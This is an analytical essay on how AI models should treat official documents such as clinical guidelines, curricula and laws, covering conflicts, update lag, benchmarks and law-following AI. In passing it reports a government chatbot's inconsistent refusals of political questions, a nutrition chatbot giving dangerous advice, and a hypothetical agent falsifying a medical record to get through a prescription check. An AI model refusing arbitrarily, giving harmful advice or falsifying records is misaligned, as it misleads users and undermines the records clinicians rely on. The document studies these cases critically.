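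A hospital can still rank guidelines for its own staff, for example by telling them to follow NICE unless they record a reason not to. A developer could do the same for a model, which would make the model predictable and easy to audit. In many cases, the choice between two decent guidelines matters less than sticking to one. But the hospital or developer has then decided the ranking itself, and users ought to know about it.

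### A course that state rules seemed to forbid

Education has both kinds of authority, and they can clash. Many American high schools offer Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which end in an exam that can earn university credit. The College Board, a non-profit organisation, sets the content. In its psychology course, it asked students to describe how sex and gender influence development. In April 2023, Florida's education board extended a ban on classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity to nearly all grades, with exceptions for content that state standards required and for some health lessons.

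In August 2023 the College Board announced that Florida had effectively banned AP Psychology. It warned that a school could not use that name for the course if it left out the topic. Teachers who covered the topic risked breaking a state rule and losing their licences, so no lesson plan could satisfy both documents if they meant what they appeared to mean.

The state's rule had legal force and the College Board's course description did not, so a model that applied legal precedence would have left the topic out. The resulting course would have been lawful, but students would have lost the AP label they had signed up for. Florida's education commissioner eased the conflict the day after the College Board's announcement by writing to schools that they could teach the whole course in a way that suited the students' age. Some districts had already switched to other courses, though, and some teachers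 remained nervous. A model can't give schools that permission, but a lesson planner that tells the teacher about the conflict gives the school a chance to ask for it.

### Choosing a jurisdiction

Laws that apply in different places can contradict each other without any problem. When a case involves more than one place, lawyers ask which place's law governs it. In the European Union, for instance, the law of the country where the damage occurred usually governs a claim for injury. Courts sometimes consider other connections too. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a passenger hurt in Ontario sued the driver. Ontario law barred such suits, but the New York court applied New York law because both people lived in New York and their trip had begun there.

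A chatbot can often resolve an apparent contradiction by finding out which document applies to the user's question. American states, for example, set their own vaccine requirements for school attendance, so a chatbot should ask where the child will go to school and then look up that state's law. A parent who asks "does my daughter need this vaccine?" may want to know whether she needs it to start school or whether it is good for her, and the apparent conflict sometimes disappears once the chatbot finds out which.

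Location works less well for the medical question. Greater Kansas City spans Kansas and Missouri. According to KFF's count in May, Kansas relies on sources other than the CDC for all childhood vaccines, and Missouri does not. If the January schedule came back into force, children living a few streets apart could fall under different recommendations despite being exposed to the same viruses. A model could correctly report what each state recommends, but it would be odd for its own assessment of the vaccine's benefits to depend on which state a child lives in.

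Clinical guidelines can differ between countries for good medical reasons, such as how common a disease is, which drugs are available and what a health service can afford. A developer who considers a guideline unsuitable for such a reason should be able to identify the relevant difference, beyond the fact that the guideline comes from another country.

### Ranking by evidence

If guidelines are worth following because of the evidence behind them, a model could follow whichever recommendation has better evidence. This is closer to how doctors think than legal precedence is, and it would sensibly favour a recommendation based on several large trials over one based on a committee's opinion.

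This method often won't settle a conflict, though. Nearly half of the heart recommendations that Gomes and colleagues examined rested on expert opinion, so many conflicts will be between one set of experts and another. Evidence grades also measure how certain an effect is, not how much it matters to the patient. Large trials show that SGLT2 inhibitors protect the kidneys, but there is less trial evidence about patients with symptoms of low blood pressure, partly because researchers tend to exclude them, as they did in the DAPA-HF heart failure trial. A model that ranked the two rules only by their evidence could therefore give the drug to the dizzy man.

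Guideline writers can also disagree about the same evidence. For ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), NICE's 2021 guideline advises against cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as a primary treatment, while Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) reported a short-term benefit from it. Chen (2026) explains in *ARCagent* that the two bodies differ because they appraised the same British trial, PACE, differently. A model therefore can't resolve the disagreement by comparing the quality of each side's studies.

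### Showing both sides

ARCagent, a question-answering system for ME/CFS, does not try to choose between guidelines that disagree. It draws on 1,706 passages from ten sources and has a registry, a plain-text list that records every guideline's position on four disputed topics: graded exercise (activity that increases by fixed steps), CBT, how to diagnose the illness and what to call it.

When a question contains a phrase linked to one of these topics, the software compares the positions of the sources it has retrieved. If they differ, it adds an instruction to the prompt to present the disagreement and attribute each position to its source. If they agree, it adds a note that there is consensus. Passages marked as conflicting gain a point in the ranking when the user asks about a disagreement and lose two when the question triggers no registered topic. No source can supply more than two of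 the retrieved passages, which stops the longest guideline from crowding out the others.

With the registry, the language model doesn't have to detect the contradiction, a task GPT-5 did badly in the SGLT2 study. A clinician can also read, correct and update the registry without retraining anything.

The penalty is more questionable. It keeps old arguments out of routine answers, but a patient may ask whether to walk a little further every day without knowing that this resembles graded exercise. The trigger phrases include everyday wording to catch such questions. If they miss one, the software ranks the passages about the disagreement lower when the patient most needs them.

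Chen tested ARCagent on 1,200 questions, with a small Llama model judging the answers. On questions about conflicts between guidelines, the system scored 92.5%. Its base model, Grok-4.20, scored 87.6% by itself and 86.2% in a version of the system without the conflict-aware ranking, so retrieval alone did not help. Without the system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 89.4%.

These gains are modest and may not be real. Three medical graduate students also rated answers without knowing which system had produced them. Across all question types, they gave Grok-4.20 alone 94.1% and ARCagent 93.6%. When Chen removed every IQWiG passage from the store, ARCagent could no longer retrieve one side of the dispute over CBT, yet its score on conflict questions fell only to 90.7%. The model may have already known the German position, or the scoring may not depend much on whether both sides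 appear.

Presenting both sides suits a doctor better than a worried parent at the pharmacy, who may want to know what to do. It can also make two positions look equally sound when they are not. A registry entry for the vaccine schedules, for example, should mention that a court had put the CDC's January schedule on hold and that the CDC's own panel had not reviewed it. Deciding what goes into such an entry still takes judgement, but readers can inspect that judgement in the registry.

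A person can check four entries in an afternoon, but not 2,442. A solver could draft a longer registry, and clinicians could then delete the ordinary contraindications and keep the cases that would make a doctor hesitate.

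## What happens when the document changes or falls behind?

A registry of disagreements between guidelines is correct only until one of the guidelines changes. The same goes for anything else that a developer builds from an official document, such as a prompt, a rubric or a set of training examples. Suppose important new evidence appears at time *t*₀, the issuing body publishes a revised document at *t*₁, and the model begins to follow the revision at *t*₂. The total lag is

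*t*₂ − *t*₀ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

During the first delay, a model can follow its document perfectly and still give outdated advice, because the document is out of date. During the second delay, the current document is sound, and the fault lies with the model or the developer who has not updated it.

### How quickly guidelines go out of date

*Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) compared 17 guidelines from a US government agency with newer studies and surveyed the original panel members. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The researchers could not decide about the last. They estimated that half of the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years, and recommended checking guidelines every three years.

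A whole guideline can need an update because of a few recommendations. A model usually applies one recommendation at a time, so figures for individual recommendations are more useful. Of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines published in 2008 and 2009, 92.0% were still valid after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four. A recommendation counted as out of date if reviewers found a study that could justify updating it. New evidence changed the direction of only one recommendation, and most of the important studies changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation, so many of the outdated recommendations were due for revision but not wrong. Agreement between reviewers about which studies were important was also poor.

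The pace of change varies a lot between fields. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations that NICE issued during the pandemic. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it, but the median for drug recommendations was 335 days. An earlier analysis of whole NICE guidelines found a median lifespan of five years.

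Many issuing bodies set a fixed date for the next review. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, point out that a review on a fixed date can waste effort if the field changes slowly, or come too late if it changes quickly. Some guidelines don't get a review at all. *Finding a needle in a haystack*, a search for guidelines on the psychological care of cancer patients, excluded guidelines most often because nobody had updated them in the past ten years.

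### Living guidelines and GUIDE

Developers of a living guideline keep searching for new evidence and revise individual recommendations without waiting to redo the whole text. NICE ran its Covid-19 guidelines this way, and McFarlane and colleagues found that it published changes an average of 29 days after deciding to make them. Updates to Australia's living stroke guidelines take longer, about six months from the start of an update to its submission for government approval.

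Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, surveyed people who write and use the living stroke guidelines. More than half of the writers who answered the question said the living approach had increased their workload, and some worried about long-term funding. Among users, 69% said they trusted the guidelines more than the earlier fixed versions. But only about 1% of the users on the mailing list replied, and they were probably keener than the rest.

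Language models could take over some of this work. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models turn a clinical question into search criteria, find and screen studies, extract the results, grade the evidence and draft a recommendation. Two models work in parallel on several steps, and the software refers their disagreements to an expert. Experts also check the scope at the start and make the final decision.

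The team tried GUIDE on a question from NICE's 2017 guideline on cataracts, which told surgeons not to offer multifocal lenses (meant to give clear vision both near and far). Two specialists working with GUIDE finished a revision in 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of their own work, and changed the advice to "consider" offering them. A group working without GUIDE took 23 days and reached much the same conclusion. Fifteen other eye specialists then rated their agreement with each recommendation from 1 to 5, without knowing its source. The average was 3.7 for the GUIDE version, 3.9 for the version written without GUIDE and 1.5 for NICE's original.

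Comparing 192 minutes with 23 days is a little unfair, because the first figure is working time and the second is calendar time. The hours that Lin and colleagues report for the human group's screening, data extraction and evidence grading add up to 138, which is still far more than 192 minutes. The human group's time also included three days of deliberation by a committee of eight people. GUIDE's panel consisted of the two specialists and several language models in roles such as health service commissioner and patient. A language model in the role of a patient hasn't had cataract surgery, and NICE's committees consider patients' views partly because doctors can't supply them.

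The experts greatly improved the work. On 12 other NICE questions about eye conditions, GUIDE's ratings of how certain the evidence was agreed with NICE's 86% of the time, compared with 69% without the experts and the cross-checking between models. The unsupervised system sometimes rated a trial's method of assigning patients as sound just because the report contained the word "sealed", whereas experts noticed that important details were missing.

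Cross-checking also fails to flag a number that both models miss. On 20 questions from other specialties, GUIDE missed 19% of the data it should have extracted. An issuing body that used GUIDE would therefore still need people to read the studies, and it would still need time for consultation and approval.

### A curriculum on a longer cycle

Curricula mostly change when a government decides that they should, and this can take a long time. No trial can show that a history syllabus is out of date, as one can for a clinical guideline. In the Department for Education's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026), the education secretary, Lucy Powell, said that England's curriculum had not kept pace with the world. Schools will start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028, more than four years after the government announced the review.

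The timetable for the new national curriculum has already slipped. In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that the consultation would open in September and the final text would be published in spring 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Curriculum* (2026). In October, Tes' *National curriculum consultation delayed until 'later this year'* (2026) reported a delay. The consultation now closes on 7 February 2027, and the Department for Education plans to publish the curriculum in summer 2027. In *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, the government had promised schools four terms to prepare, but publication in summer leaves them about three.

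During those terms, the newest curriculum will not be the one in force. The Historical Association's *Curriculum Review History key takeaways and timeline* shows a stage when schools have the final programmes of study but are not yet legally required to teach them. The change will also reach pupils at different times, because updated GCSEs, the exams pupils usually take at 16, arrive in phases from September 2029. In autumn 2028, a lesson assistant may need the new curriculum for a 12-year-old and the old exam content for a 15-year-old, so replacing the old file with the new one would give the older pupil the wrong lesson.

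### Laws that have not started and laws that have ended

In the UK, an Act of Parliament takes effect on the day of royal assent unless it provides otherwise, and many Acts let a minister choose the date. The Easter Act 1928 would fix Easter within a single week of April, but no government has brought it into force. A model that treated every Act on the statute book as in force would get the date of Easter wrong in most years.

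A law can also matter after its repeal. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, repealing an Act normally preserves the rights and liabilities people acquired under it. The British Nationality Act 1981 took effect on 1 January 1983. A baby born in London the day before was almost certainly a citizen whatever the parents' status, while citizenship for a baby born a day later depended on the parents. A model therefore needs the old law to answer a citizenship question from someone born in 1982.

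Court decisions often apply to events that happened before them. In *Montgomery* (2015), the UK Supreme Court changed the rule on warning patients about risks and applied the new rule to a birth in 1999.

Courts usually judge doctors by the medical standards that applied at the time of treatment. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two men sued after a contaminated anaesthetic paralysed them in 1947. Contaminants had seeped in through invisible cracks in the glass containers, a danger doctors did not know about at the time. The men lost, and Lord Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A lawyer who asks a model whether a doctor acted properly in 2018 therefore needs the guideline that applied in 2018. A researcher reading old patient records also needs the guidelines from that period, since a treatment that looks like a mistake today may have been standard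 when the doctor chose it.

In the notation used earlier, let *D*τ(*s*) be the actions that the document in force on date τ supports in situation *s*. For a question about a past event, τ is usually the date of the event, while for a patient who needs treatment now, it is today. In either case, the newest published text may be the wrong choice because it may not be the one in force on date τ.

### Can models tell the versions apart?

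Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test of this called TempoMed-Bench, described in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected about 23,000 papers from a free archive of medical articles and used a language model to link guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 chains of versions. Where they had the full text of two versions in a chain, they looked for recommendations that had clearly changed and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about them. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

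GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time, the outdated one 15.05%, and one of the other two wrong answers 2.87%. Most of its wrong answers had therefore once been right. Such mistakes are harder to notice than invented ones, because a doctor may remember learning the outdated advice.

The models did gradually worse on newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff, the date when a model's training text ends. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training text because they have had longer to accumulate citations. If they are right, a developer can't assume that a model knows a guideline well just because it came out before the cutoff. "Current" here means only the newest version in the archive, which may date from as early as 2008 and may have a successor that the archive lacks.

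The researchers then asked about the older versions by changing the year in the question. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of the same models' accuracy on current versions. They also asked whether a statement agreed with the latest guideline as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Ideally, a model would accept the old recommendation until the year of the update and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no coherent pattern. The published percentages imply only 55 cases, and the test was very strict because each case required a consistent pattern across 54 answers. Still, a lawyer with a question about the law in 2018 has little reason to trust an answer from the model's memory.

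Search tools helped more with historical recommendations than with current ones. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two systems that search medical sources, ToolUniverse and Biomni. Depending on the model and the tool, accuracy changed by −3.15 to +5.6 percentage points on current recommendations and rose by 2.21 to 14.14 points on historical ones. The best combination, GPT-5 with ToolUniverse, reached 85.3% on current recommendations but only 51.9% on historical ones.

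In one failure, the search found the right guideline but also returned other web pages, and the model answered incorrectly. A developer could reduce this problem by storing each version with the dates when it was in force and removing versions that don't apply before the model sees the results. The software would then choose between versions, which is evidently difficult for models.

### Training a model on what it gets wrong

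A developer can also retrain the model, for instance on new examples generated from the revised document. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, studied which kind of example works best. They took current recommendations from American cancer guidelines and asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they asked for its alternative and how the two differed. The training examples therefore contrasted the current recommendation with the model's own answer, which might come from an older guideline or simply be wrong.

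A larger model turned these contrasts into exercises in four formats. Three of them (short answer, multiple selection and fill-in-the-blank) dealt with one patient at a time. The fourth, extended matching, presented several similar patients with one list of possible answers, and the task was to match each patient to the right answer. All four formats used the same 2,530 patient descriptions.

The main test, SEER-Bench, has 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, and the model must use current rules to work out how far each cancer has spread. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8% with extended matching and to between 61.5% and 62.7% with the other formats. Retrieval without training reached 59.6%. Extended matching also slightly improved the model's score on a general test of clinicians' questions, from 0.247 to 0.263, while retrieval lowered it to 0.177. A small model may have trouble using retrieved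 passages, so a larger one could benefit more from them.

Probably only part of the gain comes from updating, and the rest from learning more about cancer in general. With extended matching, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on cases where the rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, but also by 6.3 points on most of the cases where they had changed less often. Training a model to reject its old answers could make it worse at questions about the past, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether theirs could still recall earlier guidelines.

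Their results also show that an outdated benchmark can make an improved model look worse. Guidelines for the most common type of lung cancer go through four to six versions a year, and only 43.8% of the lung cancer questions in an earlier benchmark, MedGUIDE, still matched current guidance. After training with extended matching, the model's score on the MedGUIDE lung cancer questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its score on the lung cancer cases in SEER-Bench, which follow current guidance, rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

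### Adding the two delays together

Suppose a fixed share *r* of recommendations goes out of date each year. The share that is out of date after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

The table compares an assumed rate of 5% with the measured figures from the Spanish guidelines.

| Age of the guideline | Out of date at 5% a year | Out of date in the Spanish guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0% | 8.0% |
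| 2 years | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| 3 years | 14.3% | 18.7% |
| 4 years | 18.5% | 22.2% |

Suppose an issuing body revises a guideline every three years and a developer needs another year to retrain its model. Just before the retrained model arrives, the old one is following a four-year-old text. On the Spanish figures, 22.2% of that text's recommendations are out of date. If the developer had switched on the day of publication, the model would by then be following a one-year-old text with 8.0% out of date, and the outdated share would peak at 18.7% just before the next revision. The delay therefore raises the peak by 3.5 points, or by about four at the assumed rate of 5%. It also raises the average outdated share over the three-year cycle from about 11% to 16%, because the model never uses a guideline in its first year, when the fewest recommendations are out of date.

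Retrieval can remove almost all of the developer's delay, since the developer can replace the stored text as soon as the revision takes effect, but it can't shorten the issuing body's delay. Just before a revision, 18.7% of the stored recommendations would still be out of date, and retrieval would deliver them word for word. The retrieved text might even replace better advice if the model had learned about a newer trial in training but was told to follow the older text.

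If the developer let the model search for new trials and update the advice itself, the model would have to weigh the evidence in place of the committee. GUIDE did that noticeably worse without experts.

Retrieval is more useful in a fast-moving field. More than half of NICE's Covid-19 drug recommendations lasted less than a year, so a model that was always one year behind would have used superseded versions of most of them. Retrieval would have helped a great deal, because NICE usually published changes within weeks of deciding on them.

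### Reasons to revise less often

Most new evidence doesn't change the advice. *How frequently should “living” guidelines be updated?* (Turner, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) looked at 44 topics in the Australian stroke guidelines. In about four years, the guideline writers added new studies to 40 of them, but changed the recommendations on only eight and were revising another six. The project searched for new evidence every month, but only 5% of the experts' assessments favoured searching that often. *Efficiency based updating of evidence based surgical guidelines* reports that most of the evidence-based conclusions in a guideline on minimally invasive surgery were unchanged after ten years.

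Acting quickly on early evidence can also be a mistake. In March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients. It revoked the authorisation in June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. Waiting three months would have spared doctors two changes of advice, but waiting does harm when the early evidence turns out to be right.

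People also need time to learn a new text. Teachers have to rewrite lessons and schools have to buy books, so the government promised them four terms. Lon Fuller, who imagined the truck in the park, argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a legal system can fail by changing its rules so often that people can no longer use them to guide their actions.

Some of these reasons are weaker for AI systems. A lesson assistant doesn't need a year to prepare for a new curriculum if the developer has tested it beforehand. But the teachers it works with do, and if it switched on publication day, it would plan lessons their schools weren't ready to teach. Frequent revisions also mean more testing, and some may be politically disputed, as the changes to the American vaccine schedule were. If a guideline changes six times in a year, a hospital investigating a mistake has to find out which version the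 model was using at the time.

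## How much authority should the document have over the model?

Once a developer has chosen the right version of a document and settled any conflicts, they still have to decide how strictly the model should follow it. There are roughly four options. The model can give only answers the document supports and otherwise decline. It can treat the document as a minimum standard it must always meet, and use other standards to decide the rest. It can follow the document by default, departing from it only when it has a reason and states that reason. Or it can treat the document as one source of evidence and weigh it against trials, textbooks and the facts of the case.

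Consider again the woman with back pain who can't exercise because of a broken hip. If the guideline is the whole target, the model reports that the guideline doesn't cover her and offers no further advice. If it is a minimum, the model works out what would help her without breaching anything in the guideline, such as the exception for kidney disease. If it is a default, the model starts from the exercise programme and gives her hip as the reason for suggesting something else. If it is only evidence, a good trial in people who can't exercise could outweigh it.

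### The case for official documents

Kolt and colleagues make the fullest case for giving official documents authority, focusing on law. Part of their argument is that companies write their model specs with little public input, and that many of the reward models that shape a system's behaviour are not public. In a democracy, by contrast, people can write to legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Officials often have to give reasons for their decisions, and an American agency's decision can be unlawful if its reasons are inadequate.

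Law is also more detailed than most model specs. Courts apply it to real disputes, and their decisions accumulate as precedent, whereas the Model Spec illustrates a principle like fairness with a few short scenarios. Law also has separate rules for separate roles, such as company director or government official. Kolt and colleagues expect a model's target to update "automatically" as legislatures and courts revise the law.

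Some of these advantages are limited. The argument from legitimacy applies to democracies under the rule of law, as the paper acknowledges, and gives no reason to obey a dictator's decrees. The model doesn't update automatically when the text does, and law often lags behind new technology. The argument also applies only partly to other official documents. NICE consults on its drafts and explains its reasoning, but courts don't regularly test its recommendations. A medical society isn't accountable to voters, and the main reason to follow its guidelines is its expertise.

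Kolt and colleagues use the name legal alignment for designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They divide it into three pathways, which give official texts very different amounts of authority:

- **Legal rules as the target.** An agent that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, whether or not the law of fraud applies to software. Someone still has to choose the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation, the level of assurance and the means of enforcement. A developer who makes these choices keeps a lot of power even if a legislature wrote every word of the rules.
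- **Legal methods of interpretation.** A model could reason by analogy from earlier cases, or use canons like the ones He and colleagues tested. The text it interprets can be the developer's own model spec, so this pathway doesn't require an official document.
- **Legal concepts as a blueprint.** Developers could borrow the limits that agency law places on delegation, or a fiduciary's duty of loyalty, which would require a system to act in its user's best interests without doing wrong. Shareholders' rights to information and control could be a model for human oversight. Here too, no official text tells the system what to do in a particular case.

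The paper calls legal alignment only a lower bound because much bad behaviour is lawful. Legal compliance would rule out hacking and insider trading, for example, but a chatbot that flatters its users and agrees with everything they believe may not break any law. Legal alignment is also not meant to replace regulation of the companies that build AI.

### America.gov and the document as the whole target

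Some services come close to treating official documents as the model's entire specification. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources" (Gounder, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). It runs on Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. At the launch, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to help connect their services to the site (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*). A version planned for early 2027 is supposed to let people complete applications and renewals.

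This design is sensible for many questions. For example, someone renewing a passport needs to know the rule that the passport office applies, and an independent opinion would not help them.

An AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), describes how the chatbot contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election on its first day. Asked about widespread fraud, it said official assessments had found none large enough to change the outcome. The next day it declined to answer the same question because it did not provide political commentary. It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden was the worst ever, citing official price statistics.

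The refusals were inconsistent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that on the morning of 30 September the chatbot refused to tell an Axios reporter who had won the 2020 election, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. The wording of the question sometimes made a difference. By the time Axios published the story that day, the reporter was again getting answers like those the chatbot gave at launch.

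Nobody outside the project has established why. Legum wrote that the chatbot had been "censored", but neither AFP nor Axios could confirm a change in the settings. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The chatbot may, by chance, answer a borderline political question one time and refuse it the next. Gemini and Grok may treat the question differently. The site also stores some answers, so users may see ones that are up to two hours old. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance was a possible explanation but thought the chatbot's guardrails might also be steering answers toward the president's views. The White House replied only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer questions about the guardrails.

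A gap in the official sources can't explain the refusals, because the National Archives publishes the 2020 electoral vote, 306 to 232, and the chatbot gave those figures to other users. Something other than the documents affected the answers. A system presented as answering only from official sources also has instructions about which questions to take, and the public can't read them. In practice, its specification is the documents plus those instructions.

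The first day's answers also show an advantage of official sources. A government's records come from many bodies over many years, and the people in office did not write most of them, so a chatbot that uses all of them can contradict a president, at least until someone narrows the list of sources or edits the pages.

A chatbot on an official website can still give answers that don't come from official documents. The US health department advertised its nutrition chatbot, on realfood.gov, with the words "From the guidelines to your kitchen". According to 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum*, the chatbot gave the dangerous advice described in the headline and also answered a question about the most nutritious part of the human body to eat. The dietary guidelines cover neither subject. The system failed by filling those gaps with whatever the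 model produced and presenting it under the government's name.

### When the issuing body is wrong or captured

Health questions are a harder test of America.gov, because the official source may be wrong. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects and found both right and wrong answers. Its health answers cite the CDC and other agencies that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., runs. The chatbot may give a wrong answer because it misreported a correct page or because the page itself was wrong, and a patient can't tell which happened. Better retrieval would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

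In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported. Kennedy said he had ordered the revision, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Covid Views Don't Track With Reality That Recent Studies Suggest*. In the new text, the CDC argued that studies had not ruled out a link. But large studies had looked for a link and found none, including a 2019 Danish study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine that followed more than 650,000 children. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

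The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk because Kennedy's department had agreed with a senator to keep it. Retrieval software that split this page into passages could have given a model only the heading or only the text that undermined it, and either would have been an accurate quotation from the CDC.

A captured issuing body keeps its name and legal powers, but its documents serve the aims of whoever controls it. A committee that misjudges a trial will probably correct itself when better evidence arrives, whereas a captured body may change its text in the wrong direction. A system designed to stay up to date will follow that change, so the short lag that the previous section treated as an advantage becomes a weakness.

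Doctors can respond by looking for guidance elsewhere. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many American pediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC for trusted information, and that some are creating their own. A model built only to follow federal documents can't do this. It could only decline to answer, and its developer may have told it not to decline.

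The usual reply is that someone has to decide when an official body has been captured, and a developer is a poor choice. Nobody elected it, it may not publish its reasons, and it has commercial interests. Google and SpaceXAI, for example, supply the models for the government's own chatbot. If a company may set aside the CDC when the agency is wrong about vaccines, it may also set aside a safety regulator whose rules are expensive to follow. A hidden decision would affect every user at once, while a pediatrician who distrusts the CDC affects only one practice.

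This reply is strong against developers who quietly substitute their own medical opinions, but weaker as a defence of the captured body, because an official process earns trust by working as it should. A developer could use criteria that outsiders can check, such as whether the body followed its own procedures, whether a court has suspended the document, whether comparable bodies in other countries disagree, and whether the document cites evidence for the change. The CDC's January 2026 vaccine schedule did badly on the first two, because the agency had bypassed its advisory panel and a judge put the schedule on hold. A developer could publish such criteria in advance and name the body whose advice the model no longer follows by default. It would still be using its own judgement, but people could see it and object.

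These signs can mislead. A minister who fills a committee with allies can then follow every procedure, and a country may be right when all its neighbours are wrong. The signs also take time to appear. The court acted about two months after the CDC changed its schedule, and parents were asking chatbots about vaccines during that time.

### Law as a minimum

The issuing body has less to do if its document serves only as a minimum, because the model then needs the document only to rule things out. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this for AI agents. They argue that in high-stakes settings, especially government, agents should rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for but would refuse to break these laws for them.

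They worry most about what they call AI henchmen, agents that would commit crimes for their principals and help them avoid getting caught. Governments depend on people to carry out orders, and some refuse illegal orders or report them. If obedient agents replaced soldiers and officials, an aspiring dictator would need far fewer willing humans. Requiring agents to follow the law would restore some of that resistance.

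They would also have the law impose duties on AI agents directly. Corporations already have legal duties without being human, and an agent could have duties without having rights. Kolt and colleagues describe both this approach and another, designing agents to act as if the law applied to them, which would need no change in the law. O'Keefe also contributed to that paper, so the two works are not independent support for the idea.

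Choosing a core of serious laws avoids some of the trouble with unwritten practice. Few people would want an agent that treats a minor parking rule like the law against murder. But someone has to choose those laws, and if the developer does, it regains some of the private discretion that relying on law was supposed to remove.

The hardest objection to having AI systems follow the law is that laws can be unjust. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 allowed officials to command bystanders to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and anyone who hid them faced up to six months in prison. A law-following agent in 1850 would have refused to help hide a fugitive. Requiring it to follow only core constitutional law would not have solved the problem, because the Constitution itself required the return of people who had escaped.

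Treating the law as a minimum still helps with many unjust laws, because most laws that allow an injustice don't require anyone to take part in it. If a state permits a landlord to evict a sick tenant in winter, a model can decline to write the eviction letter without breaking any law. The conflict arises only when the law commands something wrong or forbids something that decency requires.

Even then, refusing to carry out an unjust law is different from actively breaking it. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote from jail in Birmingham in 1963 that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty. Being willing to accept the penalty shows sincerity and limits abuse. A model can act openly, but it can't go to prison, and a flaw in its moral judgement would repeat in every copy. A mistaken refusal is easier to correct, because a person can usually do the task instead. A model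 that may refuse on moral grounds, but may not break the law on those grounds, would still have failed the fugitive who needed a hiding place. It would also have refused to help the slave catcher, while a model that treated the law as its whole target might have helped him.

### What developers tell their models about law

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values Claude should weigh, including privacy, fairness and people's welfare. Claude should also consider what a highly ethical and competent professional would do in its position, and such a person follows the relevant laws, standards and procedures. Businesses that deploy Claude cannot have it take part in clearly illegal actions against users, such as unlawful discrimination.

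The constitution describes human conscience and professional culture as a backstop for cases where the letter of the law would allow something morally catastrophic, or where the law itself gets worse. Anthropic wants Claude's conduct to include the same backstop. Claude is also meant to support checks and balances whether or not the law requires them. When it disagrees with its instructions, Claude can decline as a conscientious objector, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it.

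OpenAI gives the law more authority. Its Model Spec requires the assistant to comply with applicable laws, as Kolt and colleagues note. The February 2025 version also limits how the assistant may use its own moral judgement. The assistant can consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when it interprets the rules, but it should not pursue that aim directly unless someone instructs it to. OpenAI said this balances the risk that it had worded a rule badly against the risk that the assistant would misjudge what benefits humanity.

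Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, goes furthest in putting rules ahead of results. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to start using a revised version in 2027.

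Suppose a hospital's system blocks prescriptions for drug A unless the record shows a completed exercise programme. An agent helping the doctor treat the woman with the broken hip could enter a false exercise record to get the prescription through. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent would have to stop and report that it couldn't complete the task. That seems right even if drug A is the best treatment, because a false record would mislead everyone who later relied on it. The doctor can then ask for an exception.

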